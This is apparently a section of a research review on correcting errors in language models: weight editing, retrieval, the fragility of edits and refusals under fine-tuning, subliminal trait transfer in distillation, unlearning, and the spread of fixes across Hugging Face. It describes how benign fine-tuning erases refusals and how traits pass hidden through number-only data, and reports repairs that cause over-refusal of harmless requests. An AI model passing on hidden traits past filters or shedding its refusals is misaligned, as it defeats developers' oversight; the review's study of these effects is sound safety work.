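The two failures are hard to fix separately because pushing a model harder to reflect an edit's consequences can also disturb neighbouring facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a method that plans the new values of several related facts together before it changes the weights. It abandons the edit if the plan looks unlikely to produce the intended answers. They report improvements of at least 7% on both problems. Abandoning a risky edit protects the model but leaves the original error, which then needs another remedy.

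Retracted findings raise a further difficulty, because ROME needs a new answer to replace the old one and a retraction often doesn't supply one. The journal that retracted the falsified omega-3 trial established that its data were unreliable, not that omega-3 has no effect on inflammation. A developer could try to make the model say that the evidence has been withdrawn, but these tests of factual editing don't show whether that would work, because they all replaced one definite answer with another.

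### Well-connected facts

Some facts are riskier to update than others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts, linking two facts if they shared a person, place or thing. They then taught false facts to four recent models, the largest with 31 billion weights. For example, a model might learn that the capital of France is Lyon. Afterwards they retested each model on questions it had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links from the false one.

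Errors appeared at every distance. Facts were more likely to go wrong if many other facts in the network pointed to the same answer. Updating one of these well-connected facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was clear in only one of the models. Confusion between similar names explained little of the damage, since about nine in ten errors involved names that were not much alike.

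The results are surprising because earlier research had found that models struggle most with obscure facts. Zhang and colleagues looked only at facts that a model already knew. Although obscure facts may be hard to learn, well-connected ones may be easy to disturb because the model uses the same internal pathways for many other facts. They found some support for this in three models, where updating a well-connected fact caused larger changes in how the model processed facts directly connected to it.

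In one experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 93.9% of the tested facts one link away from the edited fact became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away. Such a slow decline with distance suggests that much of the damage was general and did not spread from fact to fact, although Zhang and colleagues included 50 unrelated questions to check for this.

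The study also used fine-tuning, with 150 questions and answers for each false fact, rather than a targeted method such as ROME. The false updates may have done more harm than true ones would, because a true correction often agrees with other things the model has learned, whereas moving the French capital to Lyon contradicts many of them. The study is therefore better evidence about which facts are vulnerable than about how much damage an ordinary correction would do.

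Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes in the model's answers about a small set of well-connected facts while training it on the new fact. In Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the average share of facts that went wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using randomly chosen facts instead cut it only to 74.7%.

### Corrections of behaviour

Developers also need to correct what models do, for instance when a model helps with a dangerous request it should refuse. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 such failures, 50 from each of eight open-weight models. It tested four repairs based on *activation steering*, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers and leaves the weights unchanged.

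For each failure, they tried the original request and 19 harmful variations, such as paraphrases and translations. They also tried 10 harmless requests that shared the original's structure or some of its words. A good repair would make the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. The table shows three of the results.

| Repair and model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Change in MMLU score |
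|---|---|---|---|
| CAST on Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| AlphaSteer on Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 points |
| AST on Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |

A developer who checked CAST's repair with MMLU alone would have seen almost no side effects, although the model now refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests closest to the original failure. AlphaSteer, by contrast, did little harm to Qwen's handling of similar requests but lowered its general score. Developers therefore need to test both general performance and requests similar to the ones they corrected. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet unnecessary refusals less often than the rates in the table.

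### The strongest results for editing

Two methods from 2026 make editing look much more practical than it did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, introduced StableEdit, a method that keeps working through very long series of edits. It keeps running statistics on the changes that past edits required and uses them to rescale each new one. The rescaled updates are moderate in size and point in nearly unrelated directions, so later edits interfere less with earlier ones. Because the statistics improve with every edit, later edits worked better when some initial edits had been made first.

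After StableEdit made 500,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model scored 72.4% on edit success and 66.9% on paraphrases, up from 24.9% and 35.5% before editing. In another experiment, the model's results on five general language tests stayed close to their original level through 30,000 edits. Each edit took about a tenth of a second. MEMIT's scores had fallen to nearly zero on most benchmarks by 20,000 edits. AlphaEdit's scores depended heavily on the model, and its success on ZsRE was 86.1% for Llama 3 8B and zero for Mistral 7B.

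StableEdit clearly solves much of the problem of collapse, but its scores may overstate how often users would get the right answer. Ma and colleagues used the same kinds of measures that Yang and colleagues had found to be inflated in earlier editing research. The score for unrelated facts also rose from 38.9% to 53.8% over the 500,000 edits, although it should not have improved if the test measured only whether old knowledge survived. The edits may have taught the model the style of answer that the test expected.

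Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, did let models write their own answers. Their method, GLIME, teaches each new fact while also training the model to prefer good general answers over poor ones. It rehearses a few earlier edits each time and avoids changing the weights in directions that those edits relied on. They made all the edits in a benchmark called MQuAKE one after another on Llama 3.1 8B, and only then tested the model:

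| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | 60.4% | 83.0% |
| Reworded question | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Unrelated questions | 20.9% | 37.9% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 7.9% | 18.4% |

Teacher forcing would have put AlphaEdit's success at 91.2% instead of 60.4%, which supports Yang and colleagues' criticism. GLIME's score falls much less without teacher forcing, from 93.7% to 83.0%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a long series of corrections and repeat them in its own words. The evidence that it can reason with them is much weaker, because GLIME got fewer than one in five of the combined questions right. The low score on unrelated questions also means that the model would still lose some old knowledge when a developer adds new facts.

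### Supplying the right fact with the question

The main alternative is retrieval, which leaves the weights alone and adds the correct fact to the question when someone asks it.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) compares editing with retrieval on a large collection of factual updates. The researchers tested four editing methods (ROME, an improved version of ROME, MEMIT and WISE) on five open-weight models. They concluded that retrieval "vastly outperforms" the editing methods but takes more computation each time the model answers. Retrieval adds a search and extra text to every question, while an edit is made only once. The comparison predates StableEdit and GLIME, so it does not show how far ahead retrieval is of the best current editing methods.

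Retrieval has other advantages for correcting errors. Adding an entry to a database doesn't disturb the model's other knowledge, and a developer can reverse a mistaken correction by deleting the entry. The database can also hold the retraction notice, so the model can tell the user that a finding has lost its support, and nobody has to invent a replacement answer.

But if the search misses the correction, the model may use the old fact in its weights. Baser and colleagues point out that retrieval can also fail because the model misreads a document or the document is wrong.

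Retrieval also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the provider's database or the corrections in it. Each new download does include any edits made to the weights, although further training may undo them.

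## Do corrections survive fine-tuning and distillation?

Fine-tuning a corrected model often weakens the corrections, even when the training material is unrelated to them. An edited model may keep nearly all its corrections or lose most of them, depending on the model and the methods used. In distillation, a student model that starts from random weights can retain a correction better than its teacher, but one built on the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's quirks from data that never mention them. Correcting a teacher does not update students already distilled from it.

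### Fine-tuning an edited model

A developer who corrects a base model will want new derivatives to inherit the correction. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to each model using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or the older method MEND. Then they fine-tuned the edited models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, and asked about the edited facts again. Across different models, question sets and training methods, they tested 254 configurations.

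They compared three ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

Here $W_0$ is a grid of original weights, $B$ is a tall, narrow grid, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $s$ sets the strength of the addition. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. If $W_0$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 addition has only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many. LoRA therefore takes few computing resources and is very widely used. The third method, DoRA, is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

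The table shows how often 1,000 edits worked on the ZsRE question set, before and after fine-tuning on the common-sense questions.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
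| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Cheng and colleagues describe the fall from 93.23% to 50.45% as the largest, but full fine-tuning did more damage to the same edits. GPT-J lost almost nothing under full fine-tuning, and GPT-2 XL's MEMIT edits improved slightly. Averaged over the three models, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the editing score and the two lighter methods removed a little under 30%. These averages don't reliably predict the result for any one model, because full fine-tuning did the least damage of the three methods to GPT-J's edits and by far the most to Llama 2's.

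Larger batches of edits were usually more fragile. Fine-tuning GPT-J with LoRA lowered the success rate of MEMIT edits by about 10 points for a batch of 100 and by 30 points for a batch of 10,000. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA tended to damage edits more than fine-tuning on the common-sense questions, perhaps because HotpotQA contains more facts. A lenient test can also hide losses. With those 10,000 edits, success fell by only 5 points on CounterFact, where the new answer just has to be more likely than the old one.

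All the models were small and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023, and the newest, Llama 3.1, has 8 billion weights. The team also tried a DeepSeek model but left it out because editing it worked so badly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger models retain edits better, but their evidence is weak. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, lost the least, while Llama 2, with 7 billion, lost about as much on average as GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion. They did not test StableEdit or GLIME, the stronger editing methods of 2026.

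### Counting lost edits

An overall success rate can conceal lost corrections, because fine-tuning sometimes makes a failed edit start working. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the *Edit Flip Ratio* (EFR), which follows individual edits:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

In a made-up example, a developer makes 100 edits and 80 of them work. After fine-tuning, 60 of those 80 still work and 20 fail, so the EFR is 20 ÷ 80 = 25%. But 12 of the 20 edits that failed before fine-tuning now work, so the overall success rate falls only from 80% to 72%, even though fine-tuning broke a quarter of the working edits.

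The team's published ratios are hard to reconcile with its success rates. The highest ratio, 25.27%, comes from 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, where LoRA cut success from 89.81% to 49.97%. For success to fall that far, at least 44% of the working edits would have to flip. In another case, success fell by 66 points, but the reported ratio is zero. The team may have scored partly correct answers differently for the two measures, or the table may contain errors. The ratio is sensible to measure, but the success rates are probably the better guide to these experiments.

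When fine-tuning erased an edit, the model did not always return to its old answer. In one example, the model's original answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars had worked was Paris, and the team edited it to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the answer was London. A developer who checked only whether the old answer had returned would have missed the lost edit.

### Why edits are fragile

Cheng and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after each change. An edit caused a small shift, starting at the layers where the team had made it. Fine-tuning caused a much larger shift across all the layers, in a largely unrelated direction. The edits that survived fine-tuning had initially caused larger shifts than those that vanished. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwhelms an edit rather than specifically reversing it. The comparison of surviving and lost edits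 used only 20 prompts of each kind, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. On Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits by about 10 points and that of 100 AlphaEdit edits by 35 points. AlphaEdit's changes are designed to barely affect the model's other answers, and the team suggests that fine-tuning can overwrite them because doing so doesn't worsen the model's answers to the training questions. This is a conjecture, since fine-tuning should also do little to change parts of the model that the training questions don't use.

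An earlier study, *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025), compared edited facts with facts that a model had learned in its original training. Wen and Zhang edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and left 100 others alone. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions with answers, after removing anything related to the edits. Editing had already reduced the model's recall of the untouched facts from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning hardly reduced it further. The model generally forgot more of the edited facts during fine-tuning, and a test on Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

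The format of the fine-tuning data also mattered. ROME's edits fared badly on most tasks, but they did better than any other method's edits when the data consisted of short factual statements like those used for the edits. A developer therefore can't predict from one kind of fine-tuning how well a correction will survive another.

Leaving the edited layers out of fine-tuning seemed to help edits survive in one study but had the opposite effect in another. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48. The model kept its edited facts as well as its original ones. In Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues found that 72% of 100 edits worked when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, compared with 98% when they fine-tuned every layer.

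But the 98% may be a mistake. It and the matching figure for 1,000 edits, 90.55%, are identical to the same paper's results for GPT-2 XL. The paper's main results for Llama 2 under LoRA and DoRA are between 52% and 66%. If those are the right comparison, sparing the edited layers helped slightly in this study too. The person fine-tuning the model would still need to know which layers the original developer had edited, and even then should retest the corrections afterwards.

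### Refusals fade too

Corrections of behaviour are at least as vulnerable as corrections of facts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took models that refused every harmful request in the HEx-PHI benchmark and fully fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers. The models then complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests, even when the examples were the ones that conflicted least with the earlier safety training. Randomly chosen examples did more damage.

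*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for this kind of loss. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. The model's original training may also have used so much more data than safety training that further training easily pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations are compatible, and none requires the new data to contain anything harmful, so a company could weaken a model's refusals by teaching it to answer routine customer questions.

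### Learning a preference from numbers

In distillation, a student model can pick up a fault from its teacher even if the developer deletes every teacher output that mentions the fault. Cloud and colleagues (preprint 2025; *Nature* 2026) found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they call *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

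1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, telling it that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers without showing it the instructions about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

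The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The teacher uses the same weights to write about cats and to generate numbers, so a change that makes it favor cats in its answers also slightly changes which digits it tends to produce. A student that starts with the same weights can match those digits by changing as the teacher did. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by Blank and colleagues, supports this account. They gave a teacher its trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Students trained on its numbers always learned something close to the same pattern, even when the trait did not appear in their answers.

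Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will become noticeable after thousands of larger steps.

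Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). The paper also notes that other researchers have transferred traits between different models by asking the teacher about a broad range of subjects.

### Ten generations of owls

Developers may train a model on another model's outputs, then use the new model's outputs to train a third. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a preference survives such a chain. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each produce 30,000 continuations of number lists. They removed every continuation that contained words and used the rest to train a fresh copy of the original model. That model produced the numbers used to train the next,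 and so on for ten generations.

Each model answered 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the three teachers mentioned them in every answer. The share of answers mentioning owls was 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% (38 of 180) after ten.

Most of the loss came early, and later generations each passed on roughly 90% of what they had received. If every generation had lost the same proportion as the first, the share after ten would have been about 0.3% (0.556¹⁰ ≈ 0.003). The team can't tell whether the preference would eventually disappear or settle at some low level.

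Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the numbers-only filter, so the three chains are not a random sample. Across eight teachers trained in the same way from different random starting points, pass rates ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so the filter left very little training data and the student did not pick up the preference. The percentages for the three chains therefore come from favourable starting conditions, and a typical teacher might pass on less of its preference.

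A student could also inherit the preference without showing it. When the team removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But their internal activity had shifted in the direction associated with the teachers' preference. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested a student under the wrong instructions could therefore miss a fault it had inherited.

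### Does it happen only with LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their tests, it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also usually weakened or disappeared if the system prompt changed between training and testing. One student model that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

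Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for every rank. A later paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), tuned the rate separately for each rank and reports that the preference transferred best at the lowest ranks and steadily less as the rank rose. The peak in the middle disappears, but the results still suggest that training fewer numbers makes the effect stronger.

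Full fine-tuning does not always prevent a teacher model from passing a preference to its student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common algorithm for adjusting weights, transferred no preference at any of eight learning rates. A simpler algorithm did transfer one, though more weakly than LoRA. The study cites work by Feng in which full fine-tuning transferred a preference only with far more than 10,000 examples. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher model that preferred cats still generated cats more often than the original model did.

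Transfer therefore seems weaker and less reliable under full fine-tuning, but still possible. Vo and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their percentages should not be applied to student models trained in other ways.

### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Most defences against subliminal learning require the developer to know what trait to look for. Two recent methods try to avoid this.

Hu and colleagues search for the written instruction that would best explain a teacher model's outputs. Their method used only number lists from teachers told to love an animal, and it recovered instructions that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes worked even when training a student on the lists had not passed on the preference. But these teachers got their preferences from a written instruction, and a fault that training put into a teacher's weights may not match any short instruction.

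Egan and colleagues instead train several copies of the student on different kinds of data from the same teacher, then look for a change that appears in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three datasets push the weights towards a hidden trait by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and towards coding skill by 1, 5 and 9. The average push towards coding is larger, at 5 compared with 1, but it varies much more between datasets. Dividing each average by its variance, a measure of how much the numbers differ, gives 50 for the trait and about 0.5 for coding, so the trait scores higher despite its smaller average.

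The developer can exaggerate the change to see what it does, then remove it. In tests on animal preferences, removing it suppressed the trait and hardly affected the student's other abilities. But the method always finds some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to decide whether the result is a fault.

### From preferences to errors

The owl experiments can't show how often a student model would learn a particular false fact from unrelated data, because a preference for owls can affect many kinds of answer, while a false date or a retracted finding affects only a few. Other studies address this question more directly.

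*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared student models, trained on a teacher model's translations, with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students invented content more often. They also reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly, though they had never seen those translations. But they were better at ignoring errors in low-quality examples, so they did not copy every weakness.

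Students can also learn a teacher's overconfidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. One common cause was that a student had learned to answer confidently when it lacked the necessary fact. Correcting one false statement in the teacher would not remove this overconfidence.

Filtering can work well when the error comes from specific text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) identified 706 training examples that a student model had memorised. The researchers then deleted those examples from the distillation data and trained a new student with the same teacher, which had been trained on all of them. The new student memorised only four examples, none of them among the 706. So a developer who knows which passages contain an error may be able to keep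 most of it out of a student, even if the teacher still has it.

Whether a corrected fact reaches a student model depends on the type of distillation. The student can learn to reproduce its teacher's answers or, in *on-policy distillation*, write its own answers for the teacher to judge. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes an on-policy student that had to look up numbers it should have learned from its teacher. It followed the right steps but got most of the numbers wrong, for instance writing 0135 instead of 8135. A student that learned to reproduce the same teacher's answers got them right. An on-policy teacher can't reward a corrected fact that the student never writes, so the student may learn the teacher's skills without learning the correction.

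Behaviour can pass even between models from different families. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one inclined to avoid harm and the other to accept it, and trained student models from other families on correct answers from each. Students of the harm-avoiding version became more harm-avoidant than students of the other, even when a different model had rewritten all the answers before training. Training on a teacher's answers could therefore pass on a fault or a correction, depending on which version of the teacher produced the data.

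### Distilling a corrected teacher

Distillation can also make a correction harder to undo. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has learned, usually a dangerous ability. Existing methods tend to hide the ability, and a little further training can bring it back.

To see why, they trained a small model on English and Korean text and a second model, with the same design, on English alone. The second model served as the ideal result of unlearning because it had never learned Korean. They trained the first model to match the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the first learned it much faster, so matching the outputs had left some of its Korean ability intact. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only from the English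 model's outputs, was almost as slow to learn Korean as the English model. The same pattern appeared when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

In practice, a developer won't have an ideal model to copy. So Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods to models that had the unwanted ability, then distilled each result into a student with random starting weights. Restoring the ability by retraining was much harder in the students than in their teachers. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so an ability that never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to reach it. The students' advantage was smaller when the unlearning method had worked badly.

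The apparent conflict with subliminal learning, in which a student picks up something its training data never show, comes from the starting weights. The students in the number experiments shared a base model with their teachers, while those of Lee and colleagues started from scratch. The theorem about small training steps applies only when the base is shared. A corrected teacher can't be relied on to fix a student built on the faulty base, because that student starts with the error in its own weights.

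*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a small example of the second problem. Researchers took a network that had memorised certain passages and trained it to imitate a clean one. Its probability of repeating the passages fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, close to the clean network's, but a test of its internal activity still detected the memorised text about as well as before. Editing the network with MEMIT gave a similar result.

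Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise that damages the corrected model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{corrected}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The student's starting weights, $\theta_{\text{start}}$, are a mixture of the corrected model's weights and random noise, $N$. The developer chooses how much of the corrected model to replace, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and the size of the noise, $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the correction harder to undo, but the repair then takes more computing power. At its strongest, the method was about as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power.

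Those results came from models with about 100 million weights. The method also helped when the team used it to remove knowledge related to dangerous weapons from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. But the model's score on the MMLU exam fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between safety and general ability. The team thinks more training would reduce this drop, since they used only a tiny amount of data compared with the model's original training.

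These experiments removed whole abilities and tested whether the removal withstood deliberate attempts to restore them. They did not test whether a corrected fact survives routine fine-tuning. Still, a developer who already plans to distil a model has good reason to correct it first.

### Students that already exist

Correcting a teacher model helps only the students distilled from it afterward. Existing students, such as the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1, have their own weights, so each would need to be corrected separately or retrained with the corrected teacher.

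Retraining can take a lot of computation even when one developer controls both the teacher and the student. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) points out that, with ordinary distillation, removing data from the teacher means retraining the whole student. It proposes dividing both models into parts, with each student part learning from its own group of teacher parts. If a correction affects one teacher part, the developer has to retrain only some of one student part. But the developer must divide the models before training them, so the method can't help with students already trained the ordinary way.

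A provider can warn other companies about an error only if it knows which of them trained models on its outputs. A customer collecting training data may look much like any other heavy user. Some people also have reason to hide that they are distilling a model, because the provider's terms may forbid it. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory in September 2026 alleging that six Chinese companies had collected outputs from American models through intermediaries that made the requests hard to trace. It also reports that China dismissed the allegation.

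Other developers distil a model unintentionally, because the web text they train on includes output from earlier models, and they may not know which models wrote it. The earlier model's provider then has no customer record to search, and the developer has no reason to watch for that provider's correction notices.

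## Do developers adopt fixes to models they already use?

Developers seldom replace the AI models in their software. In established open-source projects, about one new release in seven changed which models the code named, and nearly nine in ten of those changes were additions. These figures miss some fixes, because an owner can replace a model's files without changing the model's name. Public code still names thousands of models with known security flaws, though it isn't clear how many developers chose them after the warnings appeared.

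### How a program names a model

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. A program that uses one of them usually contains its name, such as "bert-base-multilingual-cased". When the program runs, a software library fetches the model's files from Hugging Face and loads them.

Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a model's files and gives every saved change its own identifying code. A developer can pin a version by putting that code in the "revision" setting. If she leaves the setting out, the library fetches the files the owner currently offers under the model's name, so a fix can reach her without any change to her program.

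Few developers pin their models to a specific revision. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) that only 12% of projects do so, and reports that pinning was just as rare in its own data. Most projects would therefore receive a fix that the owner published under the old name, unless they load the model from a local copy. But if the owner publishes the improved model under a new name, every program that uses the old name continues to load the old model.

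New names are common because Hugging Face has no official system of version numbers. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. Of the changes to weight files, 40.87% were not reflected in the model's name or documentation, so a developer could easily miss them. Even a version number doesn't reveal much, because releases that owners numbered as major versions contained more changes than minor ones, but the study found no significant difference in the kinds of change.

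A developer who hears that a model is faulty may also have trouble finding out whether she uses it. Python projects usually list their software libraries in one file that other programs can read, but model names are more scattered. Yasmin and colleagues studied 401 popular projects and found that only 21.2% documented their models anywhere outside the code. Some programs read the model's name from a settings file or ask the user to type it, so a search of the code won't find it.

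### Parents and descendants

Someone who uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names the model she started from. The tag doesn't include that model's version, so it doesn't show whether she used the faulty weights or the corrected ones.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Most families are similarly broad and shallow, but a few run to nearly 40 generations. A fix to the base model would reach the last generation only if the owner of every model in between remade it.

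The ten largest model families grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. A fix released after the fast period comes too late for most derivatives, much as a late retraction comes after most readers have already used the paper.

A warning on the parent's page may not reach the derivative's page either. About 67% of models have a model card, the document that describes a model and its limits. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them. Laufer and colleagues didn't check whether warnings disappeared, but their data on licences suggest that owners often don't pass on the parent's terms. A derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses, such as making sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who shares a derivative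 to include a copy of the agreement. Yet when a derivative of a Gemma model listed a different licence, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts what people may use the model for. Owners who drop terms they may be legally required to pass on may well drop voluntary warnings too.

The family trees leave out some related models. An uploader can omit the tag, and different sizes of the same model, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights, often count as separate families. Even if both sizes learned the same error from shared training data, the trees would not connect them.

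### From the developer's code to the published model

A fix can stall before it leaves the original developer. Many teams develop their training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face, so a correction to the code may also require new weights. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models, which included 904 published models, in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*.

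Only 2.5% of the model families had regular, closely matched activity on GitHub and Hugging Face. In the most common pattern (39.4% of families), both sites were active together for a while, then activity continued on only one. When a team started on GitHub, activity on Hugging Face followed after an average of 15.82 days. The gap was about 9 days for newer families and 24 days for the oldest.

Ajibode and colleagues compared when changes happened, not what they contained, so the 15.82 days does not measure how long a fix takes to reach the published model. A team might correct its training code on Monday and fix a spelling mistake on the model's page two weeks later. The timing would look like a successful update even though the weights had not changed. A team might also tidy its code without publishing new weights, which would look like a failed update even though the model didn't need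 one.

To find out what the gaps contained, they read 80 changes that teams had made on GitHub while their Hugging Face pages had been inactive for at least three months. Most of the changes didn't need to appear on both sites. Several looked like missed fixes, including corrections to tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, but some of these are uncertain. For example, one corrected how a project called FastChat handled ChatGLM2, a model from a different developer, so FastChat's own published models may not have needed it.

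Outsiders couldn't tell whether a new version of the Arabic language model AraBERT reflected a correction to its training code. In March 2020, its developers corrected a line that had hard-coded the number of training steps, which could change how the finished model behaved. Almost four months later, they uploaded a new weight file to Hugging Face without indicating whether they had trained it with the corrected code.

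### Flagged models in public code

Security flaws are easier to trace than factual errors because automatic scanners can look for them. Some formats for storing weights, notably Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, and an attacker can use it to take control of the computer. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for such code and for other dangers, such as hidden changes to a model's design.

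Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026 and searched for them elsewhere:

- 3,757 of them (22.1%) appeared by name in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects.
- 657 appeared in the code of web applications hosted on Hugging Face.
- 136 had served as the base for other models, producing 419 derivatives.

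Some of these uses are harmless. For example, the flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. A model's name in the code also doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. Banyongrakkul and colleagues started with 239,586 GitHub projects that might load models, but kept only 10,260 after removing projects that were, for example, inactive, little used or made for teaching. Many of the 5,040 projects may also fall into these categories.

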